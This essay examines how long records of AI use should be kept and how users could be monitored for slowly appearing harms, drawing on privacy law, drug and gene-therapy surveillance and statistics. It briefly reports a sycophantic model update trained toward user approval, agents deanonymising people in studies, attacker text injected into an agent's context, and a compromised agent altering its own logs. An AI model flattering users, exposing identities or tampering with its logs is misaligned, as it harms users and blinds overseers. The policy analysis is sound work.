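Outcome data can show that a harm has become more common without showing why. Developers could help by publishing aggregates, such as the number of users in each region each month. This would pose little risk to privacy, but small effects are very hard to detect in aggregates. Suppose a product raises the risk of a common condition from 5% to 5.5%. Researchers who know which individuals used it must detect a difference of 0.5 percentage points. If they know only that 60% of people in one region used it and 70% in another, they must detect the difference between 5.30% and 5.35%. Detecting a difference a tenth as large takes about 100 times as many people, and a slightly older population in one region could produce the same difference.

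Individual traces are therefore valuable for establishing that a system causes a diffuse harm, and close to essential for showing that a particular person used it. But they are not enough to get a mistake corrected. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, including research papers, technical documentation and governance frameworks. Of these, 37 clearly described traces for monitoring the agent. Only two clearly described how to reverse or repair a wrong action, and one described how an affected person could challenge it. Companies may have unpublished procedures, but where they have none, longer retention alone would not help people in the sub-postmasters' position.

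### Copies, and models that disappear

Other records sometimes survive when a provider deletes a log. Setzer's and Raine's families found the conversations themselves, and a bank or hospital may keep its own record of what an AI system recommended. *Right to History* (2026) points out that no provider controls the log when an agent runs on someone's own computer. It describes software that lets people keep a verifiable record of what their agents have done.

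Private copies are useful to the people who have them but a poor basis for research. Someone who suspects a chatbot of harming them has a reason to save the conversations, while a contented user may delete them. A study that relied on saved copies would find more evidence of use among people who believed the chatbot had harmed them, even if it were harmless. A user's copy also omits the developer's standing instructions. Pustozerova and colleagues add that text an attacker inserts into an agent's working context may exist only while the agent runs, in which case nobody can recover it later from the user's files.

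The model may also be unavailable by the time anyone investigates. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, use a count of 22 models retired by three providers. The median time from release to retirement was 16.4 months, and 17 of the models lasted less than two years. If someone used such a model on its release day and later suffered the slow harm, the chance of recognising the harm before the model was retired would be about 0.3%.

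A replacement model might answer an investigator's question differently from the model it replaced. Ku and Siddiqui compared models on 50 cases that each required a decision to approve or decline. The models included Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 120B, which the hosting company Groq recommends as its replacement. The two disagreed on 19 cases, and in 18 of those Llama approved and GPT-OSS declined. Asking the same model the same question three times changed its decision in only 4 of 200 combinations of model and case, so chance explains little of the disagreement. Differences in settings might explain some of it, because GPT-OSS had a higher limit on answer length and an additional setting for reasoning. The comparison covers only one type of task, but it shows that a replacement model's answers are not reliable evidence of what its predecessor would have done.

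### The cost in privacy

Exposure records are cheap to store. If 100 million people used a product every day for 20 years, and each day's entry took up 100 bytes, the record would total 73 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives. Conversations take more space, and an agent's screenshots take far more. But the most serious harms from keeping records fall on the people whose records a company keeps.

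Keeping records longer gives a thief more data to steal and more time to steal it. After 20 years of operation, a company that keeps records for 20 years holds 40 times as many as one that keeps them for six months. If there were a 1% chance each year that someone stole the whole database, a record kept for six months would have about a 0.5% chance of being stolen, and one kept for 20 years about an 18% chance. The 1% is invented, but the ratio between the two risks would be similar for any small annual risk.

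The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than those purposes require. The possibility that a record will one day explain an unknown harm is therefore a weak basis for keeping it. Organisations may keep data longer if they process it solely for public-interest archiving, research or statistics, with safeguards, so a research register of AI use might qualify. The word "solely" seems to bar the developer from also using the register to train models, and an injured person who wanted to use it in court might need another legal basis.

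Keeping records without the content of the conversations would still raise a legal problem. A 2006 European directive required phone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when, from where and how often for between six months and two years, but barred them from keeping the content. The Court of Justice of the European Union struck it down (*The Court of Justice declares the Data Retention Directive to be invalid*, 2014). The judges accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that leaving out the content made the intrusion less severe. But they found that the records could still reveal people's habits, movements and relationships in detail. They objected that the directive covered everyone without distinction, did not require a court or independent body to approve access, gave no objective basis for the length of the retention period, and did not ensure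 that companies destroyed the data afterwards.

A record of AI use is less revealing than a phone record in some respects, since it need not name other people or places, but the times of several thousand sessions could show when a person sleeps and when they stopped working. The product's name can also be sensitive if it is a companion app or a service for people with an addiction. European employers keep lists of asbestos workers for 40 years, but those lists cover a limited group exposed to a proven hazard. A general register of AI users would cover most of the population in case a hazard was found later, which is closer to what the Court rejected.

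Supporters of a register would also have to show that it was useful. Mildebrath and González Vidal (2026) report in *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* that police and prosecutors surveyed for the European Commission in 2020 could not give reliable figures for how often retained phone data had been decisive. A 2026 study of 11 countries did find that crime fell once governments introduced retention, but only after at least a year, and apparently because people felt watched. For an AI register, that feeling would be a drawback, because someone in distress might avoid asking for help if they knew that the record would last for decades.

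Employers could also use records of AI use to monitor staff. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 professionals about the records organisations keep to make algorithms accountable, and found evidence that employees resist some of these practices. If nurses expected managers to inspect their use of an approved assistant, some might switch to a private chatbot on their phones. The hospital would then record them as unexposed, which would make a real harm harder to detect.

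### Why removing names is not enough

Taking names out of conversations offers less protection than it used to. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent descriptions of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, drawn from their posts with direct identifiers removed. The agent, which could search the web, correctly named 226 of them at a cost of $1 to $4 each. It also appeared to identify 9 of 33 scientists from partly redacted interviews about their use of AI, although the researchers could not be certain of those matches.

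In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested defences against this kind of search on 822 synthetic interviews based on real people. They took a sample of interviews in which AI systems had already correctly identified the person, and masked the names of people, places and organisations. At least one system still identified the person in 85.3% of them. Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved the average success rate, but it would make the interviews much less useful as evidence.

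Both studies probably overstate the risk to an ordinary user, because they relied largely on people who had posted a lot about themselves online. But the risk grows with time. Wen and Li cite the argument that data that seem anonymous on release can become identifiable as other information accumulates. A conversation that nobody can trace in 2027 may be easy to trace in 2047, when its author can no longer withdraw the details.

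Exposure records contain much less searchable information, but exact times can identify people too. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research in which four pairs of place and time were enough to single out 95% of people in a mobile phone dataset. An exposure record with times rounded to the month and no location would be much harder to match to a person.

### Findings that come too late

One objection to keeping traces longer is that by the time researchers explain a slow harm, the model that caused it may have been out of use for years. The developer can no longer fix that model, and the finding may not apply to the current one. Ku and Siddiqui's comparison supports both this objection and the case for keeping traces, because investigators cannot assume that a replacement model shares the old one's faults.

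A late finding can still help the people who were harmed, by supporting a claim or guiding their treatment. It can also help future users if developers carry the cause over from one model to the next. OpenAI's sycophantic update followed changes to training that gave more weight to users' approval, and a later model trained in the same way could develop the same fault. Researchers could look for such a cause by comparing users of many different versions, if exposure records show which version each person used and developers record what changed between versions. If the harm came from a peculiarity of one model, the finding would help only that model's former users.

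Whether losing traces is worse than keeping them, as this premise claims, therefore depends on the kind of record. Neither a deletion nor a leak can be undone, so irreversibility alone does not settle whether to keep records until researchers know more. The case for keeping records is strongest when they reveal little about a person and would still be useful decades later, and weakest for complete conversations kept for every user.

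### Short content logs and long exposure records

The most promising compromise is to delete content early and keep a sparse exposure record for much longer. In the two invented examples, two years of content logs would cover 99% of the fast cases, and 25 years of exposure records would cover 95% of the slow ones. Actual retention periods would have to depend on how long real harms take to surface, which nobody knows yet, so regulators could set provisional periods and review them every few years.

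A monthly entry could contain a pseudonym, the product, each version used, and a broad band for hours of use. Twenty years of using one product would produce 240 short entries. Rounding dates to the month and hours to a band matters little for a harm that takes years to appear, and the content log would cover a harm that appears within days. But the versions need to be exact, because a name such as "GPT-4o" can refer to several versions.

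Sidhu and colleagues recommend minimising and pseudonymising data in this way, but acknowledge that this can remove detail an investigator needs. An exposure record would have shown that Adam Raine spent many hours with ChatGPT, but not that he had discussed suicide with it. The record also has to remain linkable to a real person so that researchers can compare it with medical records. It is therefore still personal data, and someone has to protect it for as long as it exists.

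Longer retention could also be limited to riskier uses, as Ezell and colleagues propose for agents that handle money. This would fit the European Court's demand for distinctions better than keeping everything, but somebody must guess in advance where the harm will be. Asbestos research, for example, concentrated on factories while much of the worst exposure was elsewhere.

### Consenting samples

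Developers could ask some users for permission to keep their full conversations for many years and to follow their health, work or finances. A panel of 62,000 people, half of them users, would be large enough to detect the common harm that rises from 5% to 5.5%. If 5% of the remaining members left each year, about 60% would remain after ten years, so the panel would have to start with about 104,000. Detecting the rare harm that rises from one case in 10,000 to two would require 470,000 people still in the panel at the end of the study.

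Only a few people would carry the burden of a volunteer panel, though it would be heavy. But volunteers may differ from other users, and those who confide most in a chatbot may be the least willing to join. Volunteers' conversations also describe relatives, patients and colleagues who have not consented. A panel could show whether a product causes harm in general, but it would hold no evidence about an injured person who had not joined.

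### Holds that begin with a signal

A regulator or court could let companies delete most traces on schedule, but order them to stop when signs of possible harm appear. European police already have a similar power, known as a "quick freeze", to preserve data that phone companies still hold for business reasons. Mildebrath and González Vidal report that civil society groups prefer it to keeping everyone's data, while governments complain that its value depends on what each company happens to have kept.

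The same limitation would apply to AI. Suppose a woman uses a chatbot heavily from 2027 to 2029 and then stops. A harm appears in 2033, and researchers publish a signal in 2035. If the company keeps content for two years, it will have deleted all her conversations by the end of 2031, so a hold in 2035 would preserve none of them. It would preserve recent conversations with current users, which could help explain how the harm arises if the product has not changed too much. Holds are therefore much more useful for fast or continuing harms than for slow ones that follow past use.

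A hold can also become permanent. Mildebrath and González Vidal cite L. M. Landerer's criticism of France, where the authorities have justified general retention of phone data by affirming a continuous threat to national security since 1994. French courts have accepted this. A hold on AI traces would need an end date and a new decision for each extension. Otherwise, a weak signal could be used to justify keeping everything indefinitely.

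### Archived models

Keeping old models raises fewer privacy problems than keeping old conversations. Researchers could run thousands of scripted conversations with an archived version and count how often it encouraged a user to stop taking medication. Exposure records would show who had used that version. With both, researchers could check whether people who used the versions that did this most often had worse outcomes, without reading any real conversations.

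Such a study depends on knowing exactly which version each person used. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) argues that European logging rules point towards a need for version attestation, meaning proof of which model was running, but notes that the AI Act does not define how to provide it. The Act also does not require providers to keep the model usable. Ku and Siddiqui observe that a provider could withdraw a model and still meet the ten-year rule on technical documentation. They recommend that organisations, at the time of an important decision, save the evidence a later reviewer would need, since the model may be gone by then.

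After a developer withdraws a model, another company may still offer it. Anthropic stopped offering Claude Sonnet 3.7 on its own services on 19 February 2026, but Google Cloud set a later date. Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators use sensitive models on the developer's premises or through a special interface, which would avoid handing over the weights.

### Who should hold the records

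A developer that holds the only trace may have an interest in losing it, and may not exist in 20 years. Users could hold their own records, which would respect their choices, but people lose phones and close accounts. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent could alter its own logs, so whoever holds them needs a way to detect tampering.

An independent archive would survive a developer's bankruptcy, but a single database of everyone's AI use would attract criminals and tempt governments to misuse it. Dividing the records would reduce this risk. A developer or archive could hold the exposure records under pseudonyms, another body could hold the key linking pseudonyms to names, and health services could keep the medical records. Researchers would see the combined data only for an approved study, with the names removed.

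European judges have already given weight to this kind of separation. In a later case about copyright infringement, the Court of Justice of the European Union allowed general retention of internet addresses where the arrangements, including strict separation of different categories of data, ruled out detailed conclusions about private life. The Court's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026) announced an opinion by Advocate General Maciej Szpunar on Belgium's 2022 retention law, and the law firm Matheson's *AG Opinion flags new data retention compliance risks for Irish telecoms* describes the opinion's approach as a new focus on data segregation. An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court, and these cases concern phone and internet companies, not AI.

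Separation protects people only while each body remains independent and competent. For a 25-year record, that means paying for security long after the product has stopped earning money. Developers could pay into a fund while the product is on sale, so that the archive would not depend on their survival. The fund would also have to cover destroying the records on time.

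## Monitoring: how long to keep watching, and what silence shows

Researchers monitor a product's users by returning to them and asking about or testing their health, skills or circumstances. This captures outcomes that would otherwise go unrecorded. Hospitals file colonoscopy results, but no institution routinely records how lonely people are or how well an accountant works without software. Retention preserves only what a company or clinic recorded, so keeping exposure records for 25 years would not help researchers study a harm that nobody measured.

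Monitoring needs a baseline from before the exposure, because a study that starts in 2035 can't measure how lonely someone was in 2027. In gene therapy trials, investigators must record all of a patient's diseases and physical abnormalities before treatment, according to the FDA's *Long Term Follow-Up After Administration of Human Gene Therapy Products* (2020). So many adults already use AI that a baseline without it is hard to find. Researchers could still test office staff before their employer adopts a particular system, or children before they first use a chatbot.

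Monitoring also has to continue after the product is gone. A girl exposed to diethylstilbestrol in the womb just before the FDA's 1971 warning would not reach 19, the peak age for the cancer linked to the drug, until about 1990. AI models disappear much faster than drugs, often within a year and a half of release.

### What it means when no cases appear

Suppose n people have used a product and none has suffered a distinctive harm. If each person's risk is p, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 3/n is the usual 95% upper bound on the risk. For a million people, the bound is 1 in 333,000.

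That figure covers only harm that would have appeared by now. If a share F(T) of eventual cases appears within T years, each person's chance of having suffered the harm so far is p × F(T). The bound on the eventual risk is therefore

3 ÷ (n × F(T))

The table applies this to the invented slow harm, which has a mean latency of ten years, in a million people who all started on the same day.

| Time since they started | Share of eventual cases due by then | Upper bound on eventual risk | People harmed in the end, at that bound |
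|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% | 1 in 5,800 | 171 |
| 2 years | 6% | 1 in 20,500 | 49 |
| 5 years | 26% | 1 in 88,000 | 11 |
| 10 years | 59% | 1 in 198,000 | 5 |
| 20 years | 91% | 1 in 303,000 | 3 |

After two years without a case, the product could still eventually harm 49 of the million, because only three of those cases would be expected by then. The same two years would be strong evidence against the invented fast harm, which has a mean latency of six months. Almost all of its cases would have appeared by then, so the bound would be close to 1 in 333,000.

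The calculation assumes that the harm never occurs without the product, that one person's case does not affect another's, that investigators are still in touch with everyone, and that somebody recognises and reports each case immediately. Real monitoring falls short of these assumptions. If it takes a year to recognise each case, the two-year bound weakens to 1 in 5,800. If people recognise cases immediately but report only 1 in 20, as Hazell and Shakir found for serious drug reactions in hospitals, the bound weakens to about 1 in 1,000.

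The most fragile assumption is the latency curve, F(T). Analysts can't learn how long cases take to appear from an absence of cases, so they have to take the curve from another source or guess it. If cases never appear before the third year, F(2) is zero, and two years without cases put no limit on the risk.

Some cases of a common condition will always appear, so silence means only that there are no more cases than expected. Suppose 10% of people would develop a condition over two years without the product. Among a million users, analysts would expect 100,000 cases, with a standard deviation of 300. Even if they counted exactly 100,000 and knew the background rate perfectly, the product could have added nearly 500 cases, hidden by chance variation. If those were 6% of the eventual total, the product would eventually harm about 8,000 people, or 1 user in 125.

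The low rate of reported problems with medical AI devices is hard to interpret. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reports of adverse events for 5.2% of the devices cleared by July 2023, and recalls of 5.8%. Both rates are lower than for other devices that took the same regulatory route. The AI devices may be safer, but *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found that the FDA's adverse event database has a lot of missing or inaccurate information about them, and no reports of some of the main risks, such as training data that do not represent the patients.

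The timing of recalls is ambiguous too. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 devices in which about 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation. This could mean faults show up early, but right truncation could produce the same pattern, because the FDA had authorised most of these devices only in the few years before the study, which left little time for later recalls to occur.

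### Gene therapy, new medicines and asbestos

Gene therapy has one of the longest planned monitoring periods in medicine. Some treatments use a virus to insert a gene into a patient's DNA, and the insertion can switch on a neighbouring gene that causes cancer. In trials in France and Britain, several children treated for a severe immune deficiency developed a leukaemia-like disease years later. The FDA therefore recommends 15 years of follow-up for products that insert themselves into DNA. It recommends up to 15 years for products that edit genes or can cause lasting infections, and up to five years for a common type of virus that rarely inserts itself.

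These periods depend on how long the product lasts in the body, when harm is likely to appear, how long patients are likely to live, and how often they would get the same illnesses without the product. If laboratory studies show that a product does not persist, edit or enter DNA, or lie dormant and reactivate, the company may not need long follow-up. Nobody has a comparable test for AI that would show, for example, whether a chatbot's influence has worn off.

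Patients have a physical examination every year for the first five years, after which a yearly phone call or questionnaire may be enough. Companies can ask the FDA to shorten the follow-up if tests no longer detect the product.

European additional monitoring is shorter and looser. Regulators put a black triangle on the leaflets of certain medicines to encourage doctors and patients to report side effects. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2019) explains that the triangle marks medicines with less evidence behind them, including those with a new active substance. It normally stays for five years, or until the company has met any special conditions, such as completing a safety study. The European Medicines Agency's *List of medicines under additional monitoring* shows several medicines from 2021 coming off simply because five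 years had passed. Yet among the American drugs that Downing and colleagues followed, a quarter of those with a safety event had the first one at least six years after approval.

The triangle's effect on reporting is doubtful. The agency compared reports on 11 medicines in the year before and the year after they joined the list. Reporting grew faster for two of the five with new substances, with no clear change for the other three. Among the six listed because of a required safety study, growth slowed for three and did not change for the rest. The sample was small, but one reason for the weak result may be that only 36% of respondents to a survey showed an acceptable understanding of the symbol. A label on a chatbot asking users to report slow harms would probably do no better.

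The rules for asbestos workers concentrate health checks in the wrong years, when the risk of mesothelioma is still low. The European Union's *Directive 2009/148/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) requires a health assessment, including a chest examination, before exposure begins and at least every three years while it continues. After exposure ends, surveillance continues only if the responsible doctor or authority considers it necessary. If a man works with asbestos from 25 to 35, the compulsory checks stop ten years after his first exposure. By the Peto formula, his annual risk of mesothelioma at 65 will be about 84 times higher than at 35. The disease is so lethal that lifelong checks might not save him, but they would help researchers measure the harm and might help his family claim compensation.

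### What the AI Act and the FDA expect

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a plan for monitoring them in use. Providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime, including data from the organisations that use it. The monitoring period therefore depends on how long the system lasts, whereas gene therapy follow-up is timed from each patient's treatment. If a provider retires a system after 16 months, Article 72 does not require it to find out what happened to former users in the following ten years.

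Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

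These deadlines suit sudden failures. If a diffuse harm has a relative risk of 1.2, the probability that the system caused any one case is about 17%, so a provider could reasonably decide that no individual case qualifies. Like the Act's logging rules, both articles cover only high-risk systems, which leaves out most general chatbots.

Few of the FDA's public summaries for AI medical devices include a study planned to monitor the device once it is on the market. Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024), in *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices*, read the summaries for 692 devices authorised between 1995 and 2023 and found that 62 contained a prospective study for post-market surveillance. This is the source of the often-repeated statistic that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a surveillance plan. But a surveillance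 plan need not include a prospective study, and a manufacturer may have had one that the summary left out, so the 9% is better evidence about what the FDA publishes than about what manufacturers do.

There is even less evidence on whether AI medical devices improve patients' health. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined 1,357 authorised devices and found that only three had been tested for this.

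### Who could run a long study

Developers have the best view of how people use their systems. Lange argues that they have a duty to look for slow harms, because a drift over months that one user cannot notice may be obvious in data from many users. On this view, a developer that could detect such a pattern and does not is at fault even if it could not have prevented the harm. Lange also wants independent reviewers, with access to the developer's cost models, to check any claim that monitoring would be too expensive. He concedes that the duty gives developers more power over users because it requires closer monitoring.

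Williams and colleagues say developers rarely monitor psychological outcomes systematically, beyond acute crises such as suicide risk. They want developers to follow conversations across many sessions for signs of gradual harm, such as growing dependency or increasingly distorted beliefs. But the conversations end when a person stops using the product, and they show only what the person chose to type.

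Employers and hospitals can observe some of the rest. In *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, most of whom work for Google, divide monitoring between developers, who track changes in the model, and the organisations that adopt it, which track safety in use. They think complaints alone are unlikely to be enough, and treat monitoring health outcomes as a long-term ideal that separate data systems may obstruct. This division also leaves out people who use a chatbot at home, because no adopting organisation monitors their safety.

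A university or public health institute would be better placed to follow such people, using regular surveys linked to their medical records with their consent. It could also follow people who switch between companies' products. The FDA's *Postapproval Methods to Capture Safety and Efficacy Data* (2025), a draft guidance on cell and gene therapies, warns that American medical records become fragmented when patients change doctors or insurers. Purpose-built registries can collect the same measurements from everyone, but the people who join may be more or less severely ill than average. Researchers must ask any teenagers who take part for their own consent when they become adults.

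Whoever runs the study needs funding that will last until it ends. The draft recommends that companies plan and fund follow-up in case they close before it is complete. According to FDA Law Blog's *Strengthening Postapproval Monitoring*, long follow-up of gene therapies has proved difficult partly because companies close within the 15 years. A fund like the one suggested for archives of AI records could also pay for studies of users.

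### Choosing outcomes and combining versions

Researchers should choose the main outcomes before they see the results. If they test 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level and the product affects none of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Testing each at 0.25% lowers that chance to about 5%, but the study needs nearly twice as many people to detect the same effect. For the common harm that rises from 5% to 5.5%, it needs about 59,000 people in each group instead of 31,000.

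Researchers should choose what to measure based on how the harm might arise. The FDA asks gene therapy investigators to record new cancers, blood disorders, infections, and neurological and autoimmune conditions because the products could plausibly cause them. For a writing assistant, researchers might give users a yearly timed test without the assistant. For a companion chatbot, they might use a loneliness scale and ask how many people the user saw that week. They should also ask an open question about anything unexpected, and treat the answers as signals to investigate, not as findings.

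They also need to decide how large a change would matter. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, propose a formal test for medical AI that makes predictions. If M₀ is a model's performance before release and M₁ its performance afterwards, the monitor raises an alarm when the data show that

M₀ − M₁ > τ

where τ is the largest acceptable drop. The test controls the rate of false alarms, but it needs the right answers to compare with the model's, and these may arrive late. A model that predicts cancer within five years can't be fully checked for five years. The method also monitors the model and not the people who use it. A diagnostic system could remain accurate for a decade while its doctors lost the ability to work without it, and this test would raise no alarm.

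Frequent updates also make slow harms harder to detect. If researchers study each version separately, each group is small, and hardly anyone will have used only one version for long enough to develop a slow harm. If they combine all versions, they may dilute a harm that comes from one of them. Suppose three versions have equal numbers of users and only one is harmful. Combining them cuts the average effect to a third. Detecting an effect that small requires about nine times as many people, but combining the versions supplies only three times as many.

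A sensible default for slow harms is to count a person's total use of the product, across all versions, as one exposure. Researchers can also name in advance a few features that might matter, such as long-term memory or training on users' approval, and compare people by how long they used versions with each feature. Gene therapy offers some support for combining versions this way. The FDA lets companies draw on experience with similar products when judging the risk of delayed harm. Pink Sheet's *Long-Term Postmarket Studies For Gene Therapies May Need To Be Combined, Standardized* reports an industry suggestion that separate 15-year studies could eventually merge because running many of them would not be cost-effective.

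### The case against long monitoring

One objection is cost. A panel that started with 104,000 people and lost 5% a year would cost about $42 million over ten years if surveying and testing each member cost $50 a year. The $50 is a guess. A large developer could afford the total, but a university would struggle to. The same money might also prevent more harm if spent on problems that are already visible.

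False alarms can also do harm, by frightening people away from a useful tool or leading a developer to remove a feature that was helping them. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms, but the study then takes longer to detect a real harm.

People also drop out, and AI users may be harder to keep than patients. The year-long survey of Character.AI users reached only 37% of them a second time. A panel of 100,000 that kept losing members at that rate would have about 700 left after five years, although losses usually slow once the least committed have gone. Dropout matters most if the harm makes people leave. Someone who has become depressed may stop answering surveys, which would make the remaining members look healthier than the product's users are.

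Following patients for 15 years has proved hard even in gene therapy, where they have a strong reason to stay in touch with their doctors. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Struggling With Long-Term Follow-Up Requirements For Gene Therapies* reports that retiring physicians are among the obstacles, and that Nicole Verdun, then head of the responsible FDA office, acknowledged the agency might need help. After the industry complained, she said the FDA was considering more efficient studies, according to Pink Sheet's *Shorter Gene Therapy Postmarket Studies ‘On The Table’*.

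### When to stop

Researchers can set a study's stopping point by deciding in advance how small a risk they want to rule out. Suppose the target is an eventual risk of 1 in 10,000 for the invented slow harm. If no cases have appeared, the bound falls to that level when n × F(T) reaches 30,000. The table shows how long this takes for panels of different sizes.

| People at the start | If nobody leaves | If 5% leave each year |
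|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 3.4 years | 3.7 years |
| 100,000 | 5.5 years | 6.3 years |
| 50,000 | 10.1 years | 18.6 years |
| 30,000 | Never | Never |

A larger panel reaches the target much sooner, while a panel of 30,000 would never reach it. But a large panel finishes quickly by relying on the few cases that appear early, so its result depends heavily on the assumed latency curve. If the harm cannot begin before the seventh year, the panel of 200,000 will stop after 3.4 years with no evidence about it. It would be safer to also set a minimum monitoring period, based on the longest latency that researchers consider plausible, and to replace the yearly tests with a short questionnaire after the first few years.

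Monitoring can restart after it has stopped. MHRA's *FOI 23 1013 Black Triangle Medication*, a reply from the British medicines regulator to a freedom-of-information request, notes that a medicine can go back on the additional monitoring list if regulators impose new conditions. A study of AI users could likewise resume if signs of harm appeared elsewhere, as long as the institute running it had kept the baseline results and a way to contact the members.
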